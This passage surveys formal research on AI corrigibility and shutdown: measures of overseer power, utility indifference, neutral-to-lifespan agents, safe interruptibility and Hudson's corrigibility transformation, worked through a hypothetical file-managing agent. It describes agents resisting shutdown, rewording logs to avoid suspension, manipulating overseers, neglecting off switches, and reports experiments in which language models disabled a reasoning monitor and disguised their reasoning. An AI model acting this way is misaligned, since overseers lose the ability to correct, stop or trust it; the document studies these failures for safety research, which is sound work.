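In 2020 Turner also worked out a measure of how much a person can change an agent's future behaviour, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility:

C = max I(π_H ; π_AI)

Here π_H is the person's policy now, meaning how she acts in each situation, and π_AI is the agent's policy at some chosen later time. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one policy tells us about the other. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the policies she can follow.

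If the administrator can reliably give the file agent any one of eight sets of instructions, C is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the agent locks her out, C is 0. Manipulation also lowers C. With two sets of instructions, C is 1 bit if she can reliably install either one. If the agent has a 50% chance of tricking her into installing the first set whenever she tries to install the second, C falls to about 0.32 bits.

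Turner warns against building an AI to maximise C. C measures how much the overseer's actions affect the agent, but not whether they get her what she wants. An agent that always did the opposite of what she specified would score as well as one that obeyed, because her instructions would still determine its behaviour. An agent maximising C could raise its score by offering her thousands of settings that make no practical difference. It could even kill her just before installing the policy she had chosen.

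### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2024 that designers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Such a system would file documents or cure diseases only because its overseers had asked it to. The main reason, according to *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, is that corrigibility fails in an AI whose other goals conflict with it. An agent that values both finishing its filing and staying open to correction has to trade one off against the other, because filing nearly always goes better without interruptions.

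Harms thinks the 2015 work on corrigibility went wrong by trying to balance an ordinary goal against a willingness to shut down. He compares assembling corrigibility from separate parts to growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together. He also argues that corrigibility is simpler than human values, so designers have less to get right, and that if they nearly succeed, people might still be able to repair the AI. He has since become less confident of this last claim. The 2024 summary describes the approach as a way to gain time during a dangerous period and leaves open whether it would work in the long term.

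Harms then tried to express the goal as a formula. He started from power, which on his account a person has when her values shape the world through her actions. The formula compares two averages:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

In both averages, the outcome is scored by v, a set of values drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In the first, the person acts on v, which leads to outcome d. In the second, she acts on other randomly drawn values v′, which leads to d′. If outcomes score higher on average when she acts on v than when she acts on v′, her choices are making a difference.

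In Harms's example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Her meals are then worth 44.5 on average. If she had ordered according to random tastes, she would have got each dish equally often, for an average of 13.3. The difference, about 31, is her power with these tastes, and averaging over all possible tastes gives the full measure. If her servants always brought what she ordered, her power with these tastes would rise to about 57.

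Suppose an AI makes the queen order pizza, whatever her tastes are, because pizza is the easiest dish to supply. Pizza arrives whether she acts on her own values or on random ones, so the two averages are equal and her power is zero. Her power is also zero if her servants read her face and always bring her favourite dish, because what she orders then makes no difference.

The example of the face-reading servants shows how Harms hoped to avoid the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that knew the administrator's wishes perfectly would still have to wait for her instructions, because acting on its knowledge alone would give her no power. Even if it were almost certain she wanted it to shut down, it would stay on until she gave an instruction, in case she said something else, and then do whatever she said.

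An agent could also increase someone's power by changing her values to ones that are easier to act on. To discourage this, Harms multiplied the gain in power by a measure of how closely her values resembled what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He knew this was crude, because it would deter the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with her, in case she changed her mind about something, and would stop it from protecting her against manipulation by other people. In a version that covered many moments in time, the agent might also refuse to shut down, because that would deprive her future self of a powerful servant.

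### The subtracted term

In 2025 Harms reported a more serious flaw, which comes from a detail of the formula meant to make the AI respond to people's actions. In both averages, the AI behaves as if the person's real values were v′. In the first average, she acts on v, so her action usually conflicts with the values the AI detects in her. In the second average, which the formula subtracts, her action and her values always match.

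To see what goes wrong, suppose the administrator wants the drive sorted either by department or by client, each equally likely. The scheme she wants is worth 10, the other is worth 0, and a wrecked drive is worth −100 whichever she wants. She asks for one of the schemes, and the agent can also tell which one she actually wants.

An obedient agent always does what she asks, which is worth 10 in the first average and 5 in the second, so her power is 10 − 5 = 5. A saboteur wrecks the drive if she has asked for what she really wants and obeys her if she has not. In the first average, her request matches her real wishes half the time, so the result is the average of −100 and 10, or −45. In the second, the two always match, so the result is −100. Her power is then −45 − (−100) = 55, which makes the saboteur look eleven times as good as the obedient agent.

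People usually ask for what they want, so the saboteur would wreck the drive almost every time. Harms describes the same failure on a larger scale, in which an AI makes itself incorrigible and then ruins the world by the standards of as many value systems as possible.

He considered two repairs. One was to drop the subtracted term and maximise E[v(d)] alone. The other was to keep it, but to make the values that the AI detects independent of the person's action in that term too, so that the AI would gain nothing by comparing them. The table gives the scores for the same example.

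| Version of the formula | Obedient agent | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 55 |
| Without the subtracted term | 10 | −45 |
| With independently drawn values | 5 | 2.5 |

Both repairs make obedience the better choice in this example, but Harms was not satisfied with either. One repair removes the subtracted term, so an AI that receives an ambiguous request does best by serving the most typical values. If most values favour an AI that gathers power on their behalf, it might gather power until somebody clarified the request. The other, more complicated repair still subtracts a term, so an agent could raise its score by carrying out each request in a way that people with different values would hate. Harms had noticed a similar possibility in 2024 and said it needed more thought.

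Harms decided to discard the formula and keep it only as a warning. He still thinks corrigibility is the right target. In 2024 he had already advised developers to train systems on well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour instead of on his mathematics. The failure of one formula is weak evidence against corrigibility as a target, but it leaves the proposal without a precise definition to check a system against. It also shows how easily such definitions can hide a disastrous flaw. Harms says no other researcher who read the original seemed to notice the problem, although few had examined the mathematics closely.

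### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also propose a machine that increases human power, but they measure power by counting the goals a person can reach. The machine forms no beliefs about what anyone currently wants, because preferences change and behaviour does not pin them down. A goal is any event that a person might wish to bring about, and V(g) is the probability that she would succeed if her goal were g. Her power is

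W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options, and their experiment uses ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has a power of 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes, has a power of 0.

The machine combines the power of everyone affected in a way that gives the most weight to those who have the least. No increase in power for people who already have a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. The machine also maximises only "softly", picking better actions more often but not always picking the best. Heitzig and Potham intend this as protection in case their measure has missed something important.

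The machine has no beliefs about people's goals, but it needs assumptions about how people would pursue them. These cover how often each person acts from habit, how reliably she otherwise picks the best action, and what she expects other people to do. The machine also assumes that she expects the worst from it unless it has committed to something better. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption because it gives the machine a reason to make promises, and they do not claim that the assumption is realistic.

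For example, suppose the file agent can do either of two jobs, and the administrator has two buttons. If the agent labels the buttons and follows the labels, a perfectly rational administrator can get whichever job she wants, and the sum in the formula is 2. If it does one of the jobs without waiting, the sum is 1. If it plans to respond to the buttons but leaves them unlabelled, she has to guess, and the sum is 0.5. The agent therefore labels the buttons, without knowing which one she will press.

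The machine also asks for confirmation before it acts. If a person is fairly patient and gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks her to confirm twice. We calculate from the paper's formula that this raises the value of giving an order from 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means getting the right result immediately.

The formula does less to keep the machine from overwhelming people with options than Heitzig and Potham suggest. With ζ = 2, it gives someone who picks the right one of two options 95% of the time a menu of about 18. She would then pick the option she meant only 53% of the time. The longer menu still scores higher because the additional goals she might reach outweigh the additional mistakes. An administrator might prefer five options that she could tell apart.

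Their one experiment was a small grid simulation in which a locked door stood between a person and her goal, and only the machine could fetch the key. The machine's reward depended on how many open squares she could reach, and it had no information about which one she wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that a machine can learn a useful sequence of steps from the power measure alone. The simulation had only one person, who posed no risk to the machine's operation, so it did not test whether the machine would accept correction.

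Heitzig and Potham analyzed a hypothetical machine that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Suppose a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the machine's help, and the machine estimates a 1% chance that she will use each button if it is enabled. The machine never enables the destroy button. If its estimate for that button is 0.1% instead, it enables the button only if she could reach at least about 92 goals without the machine. It usually enables the pause button, but disables it if she could achieve almost nothing on her own.

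In this calculation, being able to pause the machine adds one goal to the other 100. The overseer's control over the machine counts for no more than her control over anything else, so the more useful the machine is, the less reason it has to let her stop it. Heitzig and Potham call the resulting machine corrigible because it asks for confirmation, but a system that disables its own off switch fails the first requirement on the 2015 list. Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), again presents corrigibility as emerging from the objective rather than from a separate rule, but the button example suggests that it emerges only under some conditions.

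Deception can also increase people's power. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each would rather defect if she expects the other to cooperate, and cooperate if she expects the other to defect. If both have accurate expectations, one always reaches her goal and the other does a third of the time. The machine scores higher by convincing each of them that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating false expectations, but they are not sure that such manipulation is undesirable when it raises people's power overall. A corrigible system would have to avoid it in either case.

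### Power over what, and for whom

Many earlier proposals used a simpler measure called empowerment, which is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world. Because this measure doesn't refer to goals, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that an assistant that maximises it can prefer to give people broad influence over things that don't matter to them. For example, the file agent might have to choose between offering the administrator eight filing schemes and offering her a thousand folder colours. The choice of scheme carries 3 bits and the choice of colour about 10, so the agent offers the colours, even if the schemes would let her achieve everything she might want. In simulations of random environments, empowerment and the ability to reach goals were correlated,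 but not closely enough for one to stand in for the other.

An assistant that increases its user's power may also take power from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can no longer plan their own work. They define a bystander's loss as

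D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

where J is how much influence the bystander's actions have on what happens next, added up over time. The reference is another assistant in the same place, such as one that acts at random. They proved that the bystander loses influence overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense often enough to outweigh any benefit it brings the bystander in other ways.

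Researchers trained assistants in simulated grids where a user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and the assistant could move boxes to clear or block their paths. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even within the same layout, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. These percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem would be in practice, because the simulated people never adapted to what the assistant did and real offices have more room than a small grid. Still, the assistants reduced the bystander's influence without any motive to harm anyone, because their objectives gave the bystander no weight.

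The agent in Harms's proposal likewise empowers only its overseers, who would have to tell it to look after everyone else. Heitzig and Potham's objective includes everyone from the start, which protects bystanders but also gives the agent a reason to resist an overseer whose order would leave someone else with fewer choices. For example, if an administrator revoked a colleague's access to the payroll folder, the file agent might resist because the colleague would have fewer choices.

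People also want things other than power. Once the administrator has settled on a filing scheme, she may want the alternatives deleted so that staff stop asking about them. To an agent that values her options, each deletion is a loss. Heitzig and Potham's machine eventually obeys, because if it never did, she would not really have had the option to delete them. But it has a reason to keep delaying irreversible actions, even ones she has thought about carefully.

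### What the agent still has to know

These designs model what the overseer would do if she had various goals, rather than which goals she has. That may be easier to learn, because the same facts about her skills and habits apply to many goals. If the administrator never reads past the first page of a report, an option described on page nine adds little to her power, whatever she is trying to do. But an agent that gets such facts wrong will misjudge how much power she has. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate assumptions about people, so that the agent calculates that it has empowered them when it has not.

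The opposite error, thinking the overseer more careless than she is, threatens her control over the agent. Heitzig and Potham describe a machine that could give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. It provides the pill only if it thinks the chance of her taking it at any given moment is less than about one in a million. Most people would approve of that. But the machine also regards pressing the destroy button as a permanent loss of power for her, so it will withhold the button if it thinks she is careless. Its deference still depends on how often it expects her to make mistakes, as in the off-switch game, even though this approach leaves out her goals.

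The agent also cannot ignore its overseer's values entirely, because to avoid changing them it needs some idea of what they are and how they would have developed without its influence. Harms conceded this point when a critic pressed him on it, agreeing that his formula required the machine to develop at least a rough understanding of human values. He maintained that this was still an improvement, because designers would not have to supply that understanding in advance.

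Designers would still have to decide which possible goals count and how much. If every event a person might bring about gets equal weight, stopping the agent is one goal among many, and a useful agent could sacrifice people's ability to stop it in exchange for helping them with other goals. Designers could give extra weight to the goals of stopping and changing the agent, but it would have to be enough to outweigh all the help the agent might offer, including kinds of help that nobody has thought of yet.

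## How a forecast of shutdown enters an agent's decisions

An agent that can predict when its overseer will stop it can use the prediction to prepare for the interruption or make it less likely. Suppose the file agent is reorganising the shared drive. Its utility function assigns 100 to finishing the job and 0 to being suspended before the end. It estimates from old logs that there is a 30% chance the administrator will suspend it.

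This estimate could help her. If she suspends the agent halfway, her staff will have to work out which files it has moved, which counts as a loss of 20. The agent could spare them this work by keeping a list of every move, at a loss of 2. If it cares about their trouble, it should keep the list, because with a 0.3 chance of suspension the expected value is 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4. An agent that thought she would never suspend it would not keep one.

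But the utility function in this example counts only filing. If the agent does nothing about the 30% chance of suspension, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 = 70. It could instead reword its log so that she notices less, which lowers its utility by 5 but cuts the chance of suspension to 5%. Its expected utility would then be 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90, so the agent rewords the log, and it would do so for any loss below 25. A worse forecaster would have been safer here, because an agent that put the chance of suspension at 3% could have gained at most 3 by rewording the log, which is less than the loss of 5.

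### Override as a cost to any goal

*The Veto Variable* treats people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, because the chance of being stopped lowers the expected value of almost any goal. The argument applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. Such an agent might get rid of the people who can override it. It might also comply so well that they never object, make itself indispensable, or influence their decisions. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each option.

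If an agent's goal includes human welfare, getting rid of people is self-defeating, but the goal does much less to discourage influencing them. Suppose the agent wants to maximise the total welfare of a company's 200 employees, and only the administrator can override it. Manipulating her harms only one employee, so the agent loses at most 0.5% of the total. By the paper's calculation, this loss deters the agent only if the share of people who hold the override is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would recover by controlling them. If controlling them would recover 30% of the goal, at least 60 of the 200 employees would have to hold the override.

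The calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people and that the harm stays with those the agent manipulates. It also assumes that the most the agent could achieve equals the employees' total welfare, which the paper stipulates without evidence. The condition about correction matters more than these assumptions. An agent that expects the administrator to catch its mistakes loses something by manipulating her, however many employees there are, and the same expectation is the agent's reason to defer in the off-switch game.

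### When an agent will interfere with its button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more exact result in 2024. In his setting, which Thorstad restates, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
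- Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It does not mind if probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would do at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, except for what follows from doing so.

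An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers a press.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but Thornley also showed that such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are complete. When an agent with complete preferences prefers neither of two options, it values them exactly equally, so the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Suppose the file agent can place between zero and five thousand files, in whole thousands, in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it always prefers more files. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and it can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence the button. A patient agent will also sacrifice files to do so. If it would rather place 101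 files tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up 50 files today to make sure it is still running tomorrow.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but thinks the setting omits the most important event, someone asking the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may request a shutdown. The request warns the agent that carrying on may do harm. It also gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason not to tamper with the button, so such an agent no longer meets the sixth condition.

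The theorem does not apply to an agent that minds tampering, but it still applies to one that has only changed its expectations, because it covers whatever the agent prefers after hearing the request. If the odds of suspension stayed the same, the request would have to lower the file agent's estimate of what finishing is worth from 100 to 20 before rewording the log was no longer worthwhile.

Thornley doubts that training can produce a dependable aversion to tampering, because there are many ways to tamper and the agent might learn to avoid only the ones it met in training. Thorstad answers that designers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. That assumes much more than that the agent will sometimes fail to do what people want. His argument is about existential catastrophes, where a request to stop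 would be alarming and almost any concern for people would favour stopping. It is less reassuring about the file agent, which might waste an afternoon of the administrator's time and has less reason to read her request as a warning.

He also criticises a theorem about the goals that agents acquire in training. The theorem, from Krakovna and Kramar (2023), *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, concerns a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to states that its training never covered. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a second function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, shutting down is no longer the best choice for a patient enough agent, because it can collect the larger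 reward repeatedly. If the agent is equally likely to have learned either function, shutting down is best for it at most half the time, and less often if there are more such states.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that both are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one. It has learned something about theft, and it could learn about shutdown requests in the same way. This is a good reason to doubt the theorem's probabilities, though it remains an open question how far obedience learned in one setting carries over to another.

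### Making the agent indifferent

If a designer tries to solve the problem by raising the value of suspension from 0 to 150, the file agent will give up value to cause suspension instead of to prevent it. Leaving things alone is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 150 = 115. If the agent could raise the chance of suspension to 90% by giving up 5, perhaps by deleting a folder at noon, that would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 150 − 5 = 140. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case, an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in shutdown. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

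With these values, the agent leaves the button alone if suspension is worth between 80 and about 108. The range narrows towards 100 as the agent loses less by interfering. It also shifts with the value the agent expects from finishing the job. If finishing turns out to be worth 150, an agent that gets 100 for being suspended again has a reason to prevent suspension.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested a way round this. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that planned to misbehave would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no such reason if it were indifferent to being destroyed. Soares and colleagues worked out a version in which a correction keeps the agent indifferent as its prospects change:

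U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

U_N is the utility function for the agent's normal task, U_S rewards shutting down properly, and a is the action the agent takes before it finds out whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction f(a) adds the U_N the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts the U_S it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of a is therefore E[U_N | not pressed; a] whether or not anyone presses the button.

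For the file agent, leaving the log alone is now worth 100. Rewording it is worth 95 if the administrator does not suspend the agent. If she does suspend it, rewording is worth −5, and the correction of 95 − (−5) = 100 raises that to 95. The agent therefore leaves the log alone. It also shuts down when she tells it to, because f(a) depends only on what the agent did earlier and cannot affect what it does next.

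But the agent has no reason to keep the suspend command working. Suppose it has set up a nightly job that reads a settings file to see whether its overseer has suspended it. A software update will stop the job from reading the file unless the agent gives up 1 unit of value to prevent this. The agent gets 99 if it keeps the job working and 100 if it doesn't, so it lets the update break the job.

It does so no matter how much damage the nightly job would cause after a suspension. If that damage counts as −1,000 under U_S, the correction becomes 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so neglect is still worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds for any amount of damage and any amount of utility the agent would give up to prevent it, however small. Carey points out that an agent might even gain by dismantling the button if it can use the parts or computing power for something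 else. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard: the AI must want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

The correction also removes the agent's reason to prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues showed that, until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, an indifferent agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it. The file agent would therefore not spend 2 on a list of its moves, even if U_S counted the staff's trouble.

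Indifference also gives the agent a new incentive to get itself stopped whenever things go badly, because this raises the average result when nobody presses the button, which is all the agent cares about. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people would press it. It would also have a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news.

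Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the neglected link, because the utility adjustment that makes the agent neglect it is central to the method. One version by Armstrong avoids the neglect but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

### No preference about how long it runs

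In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers one life to another only when both are the same length, measured from start to shutdown. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, even if one of them is made better or worse, so it chooses between them at random. Similarly, a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, although she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

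Thornley argues that this agent would not decide at random whether to resist being shut down. He reasons that a competent agent never completely rules out any length of life, so resisting and allowing shutdown lead to the same possible lengths, with different odds. He adds that an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths will not give up anything to make one length more likely than another, a property he calls Neutrality. Similarly, a customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally will not bribe the ice cream seller to bias the wheel.

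His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short life, in which it makes one paperclip, and a 10% chance of a long life, in which it makes three. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the start but raises its chance of a long life to 90%. Resisting gives it an average of 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown only 1.2, so an ordinary agent resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none in a short life, and three instead of two in a long one, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is a bad one.

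The file agent would likewise leave its log alone, because rewording it lowers the agent's utility by 5 whether or not the administrator suspends the agent. But maintaining the link to the nightly job lowers its utility by 1 in both cases, so a neutral agent also lets the link decay. Thornley's proposal aims to make agents allow shutdown, and does not try to meet the other requirements on the 2015 list. It also does not guarantee that an agent will allow shutdown when resisting would not lower its utility.

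*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises the further problem that a neutral agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain, because it ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time. If the suspend command fails once in a million times, the file agent might still spend its last hour preparing for the weeks after shutdown.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested Thornley's idea on four language models. In training, each model chose when to shut down and how well to do a task. Its reward fell each time it repeated a shutdown time, and it could not see its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to pick the time at random and always do the task well. The researchers then gave the models a different kind of choice. In one example, a summary of a legal case would score 3 if the model shut down early,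 which was 65% likely, and 9 if it shut down late. The model could write a script that raised the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75% but lowered the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at each shutdown time, so a neutral agent would refuse to write it.

The models accepted such offers 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models that had the same training with an ordinary reward, but they still accepted 66% to 93% of them. On offers with only a small expected gain, the drop was 17 to 27 points, and two of the four models accepted fewer than half. Adding randomness to a model's answers could push its rate towards 50% but not below, so the training must have done more than add randomness. Still, a model that usually gives something up to delay its shutdown is far from neutral, and these choices were hypothetical.

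Thorstad's main objection to neutral agents is that they would be less useful. He compares them to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. In his example of a small grid game, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, so the player can collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one presses it only about half the time, and that rate would not change if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

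Thornley considered a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You would rather not have paid, whether you return to find the windscreen smashed or intact. Paying still makes sense because you prefer losing $10 to losing the windscreen. A neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

That defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad is concerned about the loss to its users, who often want it to keep working. If its software licence were about to expire, a neutral file agent would not spend anything on renewing it just to keep running. The administrator could make renewal part of its task, but she would have to think of it first. Cullen and colleagues measured how well their agents did for each length of life separately. On this measure, their grid-game agents did 11% to 17% better than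 ordinary ones in games they had not trained on. The researchers acknowledge that this differs from everyday usefulness, which they have yet to test, so the size of Thorstad's "safety tax" is unknown.

### Keeping interventions out of the agent's estimates

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead tried to stop interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. They asked which learning methods eventually lead to the same behaviour, however often people interrupt the agent.

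The answer depends on a detail of how the agent estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both add the immediate reward r to the estimated value Q of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action a′ in that situation, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the finance folder offers work worth 10, but half the time the administrator steps in and has the agent do something worth 2 instead. Another folder, which nobody watches, offers work worth 8. Ignoring discounting, a Sarsa agent learns to value the finance folder at 6 and prefer the unwatched one, while a Q-learning agent values the finance folder at 10 and keeps choosing it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa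 is not but can be modified to be.

Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt extended this work in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They analysed several common learning methods in a setting where a supervisor can replace the agent's chosen action with another. Agents trained with some methods ignore the replacements completely, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that reduce their reward. Two agents with the same reward and overseer can therefore differ in whether they learn to avoid correction, only because their learning methods differ.

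Hudson notes that safe interruptibility requires the agent's description of its world to leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. That is reasonable for a simple learner, but a file agent that can read the administrator's e-mails and knows about the suspend command may treat suspension as another event in its environment. It would then learn that suspension ends its rewards, and Q-learning would lead it to avoid suspension as it would any other loss.

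Koen Holtman has proposed agents that may know about the button but ignore it when they plan. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the agent works out the best plan for a world in which its goal never changes, whatever its overseers do, and carries out that plan in the real world. The file agent would plan for a week without any suspension, in which leaving the log alone is worth 100 and rewording it is worth 95. An earlier design of Holtman's, from 2020, adds a term to the utility function to cancel the expected effect of a change of goal. Hudson thinks this earlier design has much the same limitation as safely interruptible learning.

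Holtman's planner chooses actions as if it will never be suspended, so it can also plan badly when suspensions do happen. It might start moving the payroll folder at noon, planning to finish by one, even if it knows that the administrator often suspends it at half past twelve.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own design, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns almost any goal into a corrigible version of that goal. He illustrates the problem with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If it can refuse, it crosses and refuses any request. If designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press a button that disables the requests. If they reward it for accepting, it keeps crossing the tile until it receives one.

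The transformation begins by letting the agent refuse any correction at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one. It then scores each action by how well the action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all corrections, whether or not it does refuse. Finally, it adds a small bonus δ for accepting them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts corrections

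R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses them

Q is the value of action a in situation s under the original goal. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect. It doesn't care about later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future. The bonus only has to break the tie between accepting and refusing, so the agent otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal.

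The table gives the value of three options in the running example, with a bonus of 1. In the last row, the agent accepts suspension.

| Agent | Leave the log alone | Reword the log | Maintain the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 90 | 69 |
| With utility indifference | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Holtman's planner | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| With Hudson's transformation | 101 | 96 | 100 |

Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were guaranteed to survive every correction. He also proved that no other corrigible goal does better by the standards of the original goal. This second result assumes that people respond only to the agent's actions and not to its goal. If people do respond to the goal, Hudson expects this to favour the agent with the new goal, because people are likely to cooperate more with a corrigible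 agent.

In the table, the transformed agent still neglects the link. Hudson's definition covers the agent's incentives to avoid correction, so a link broken by accident does not violate it. He acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. He also advises designers to ensure that disrupting the correction channel always has some downside for the agent, because the transformation does not discourage disruption that has none. An extended version penalises the agent for creating new agents that are not corrigible, but it needs a list of the actions that create them, which would have to include the nightly job.

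In Hudson's first experiment, agents in a grid world had to cross two tiles that each shut them down 90% of the time. Only one tile was an authorised channel for shutdown requests. Across 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the authorised shutdown 89% of the time in one layout and 92% in another, about as often as the request came. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it less than 10% of the time. Agents in one of these four groups could not refuse a request, but in 63% to 80% of runs they pressed a button that disabled the authorised channel.

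In another experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. He warned them that a monitor was reading their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When he told the models how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when he described their goal as the transformed version of passing the tests, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to cheat 92% of the time, which is expected because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but not its original goal.

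The grid world results are stronger evidence for the method, because those agents learned from the transformed reward. The language models only had a description of that reward in their instructions. The description may have worked as a request to leave the monitor alone, and a plainer request might have worked just as well.

### Ranking the switch above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a direct reason to look after the switch. The agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

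1. defer to the human
2. preserve the human's access to the off switch
3. tell the truth
4. avoid large side effects
5. do the task

The task's value is capped, and the weights on the objectives differ so much that no success at a lower one can make up for failing at a higher one. Benavoli and colleagues reached a related conclusion from a version of the shutdown problem in which a person's message to the machine includes an instruction about whether to shut down. They argue that a safe machine needs preferences in which some things outweigh any amount of others.

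Suppose the file agent can gain at most 100 from filing, and its designers put a weight of 1,000 on the probability that the administrator's suspend command will work. If neglecting the link lowers this probability by ten percentage points, the agent loses 100 and gains 1 by neglecting it, so it maintains the link. It also leaves the log alone, because rewording it would mislead the administrator.

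Nayebi proved that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the situation. Another result puts an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates any of the safety properties when it acts over many steps and creates further agents, allowing for small errors in its learned objectives and its planning. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although a check over a limited number of steps is possible.

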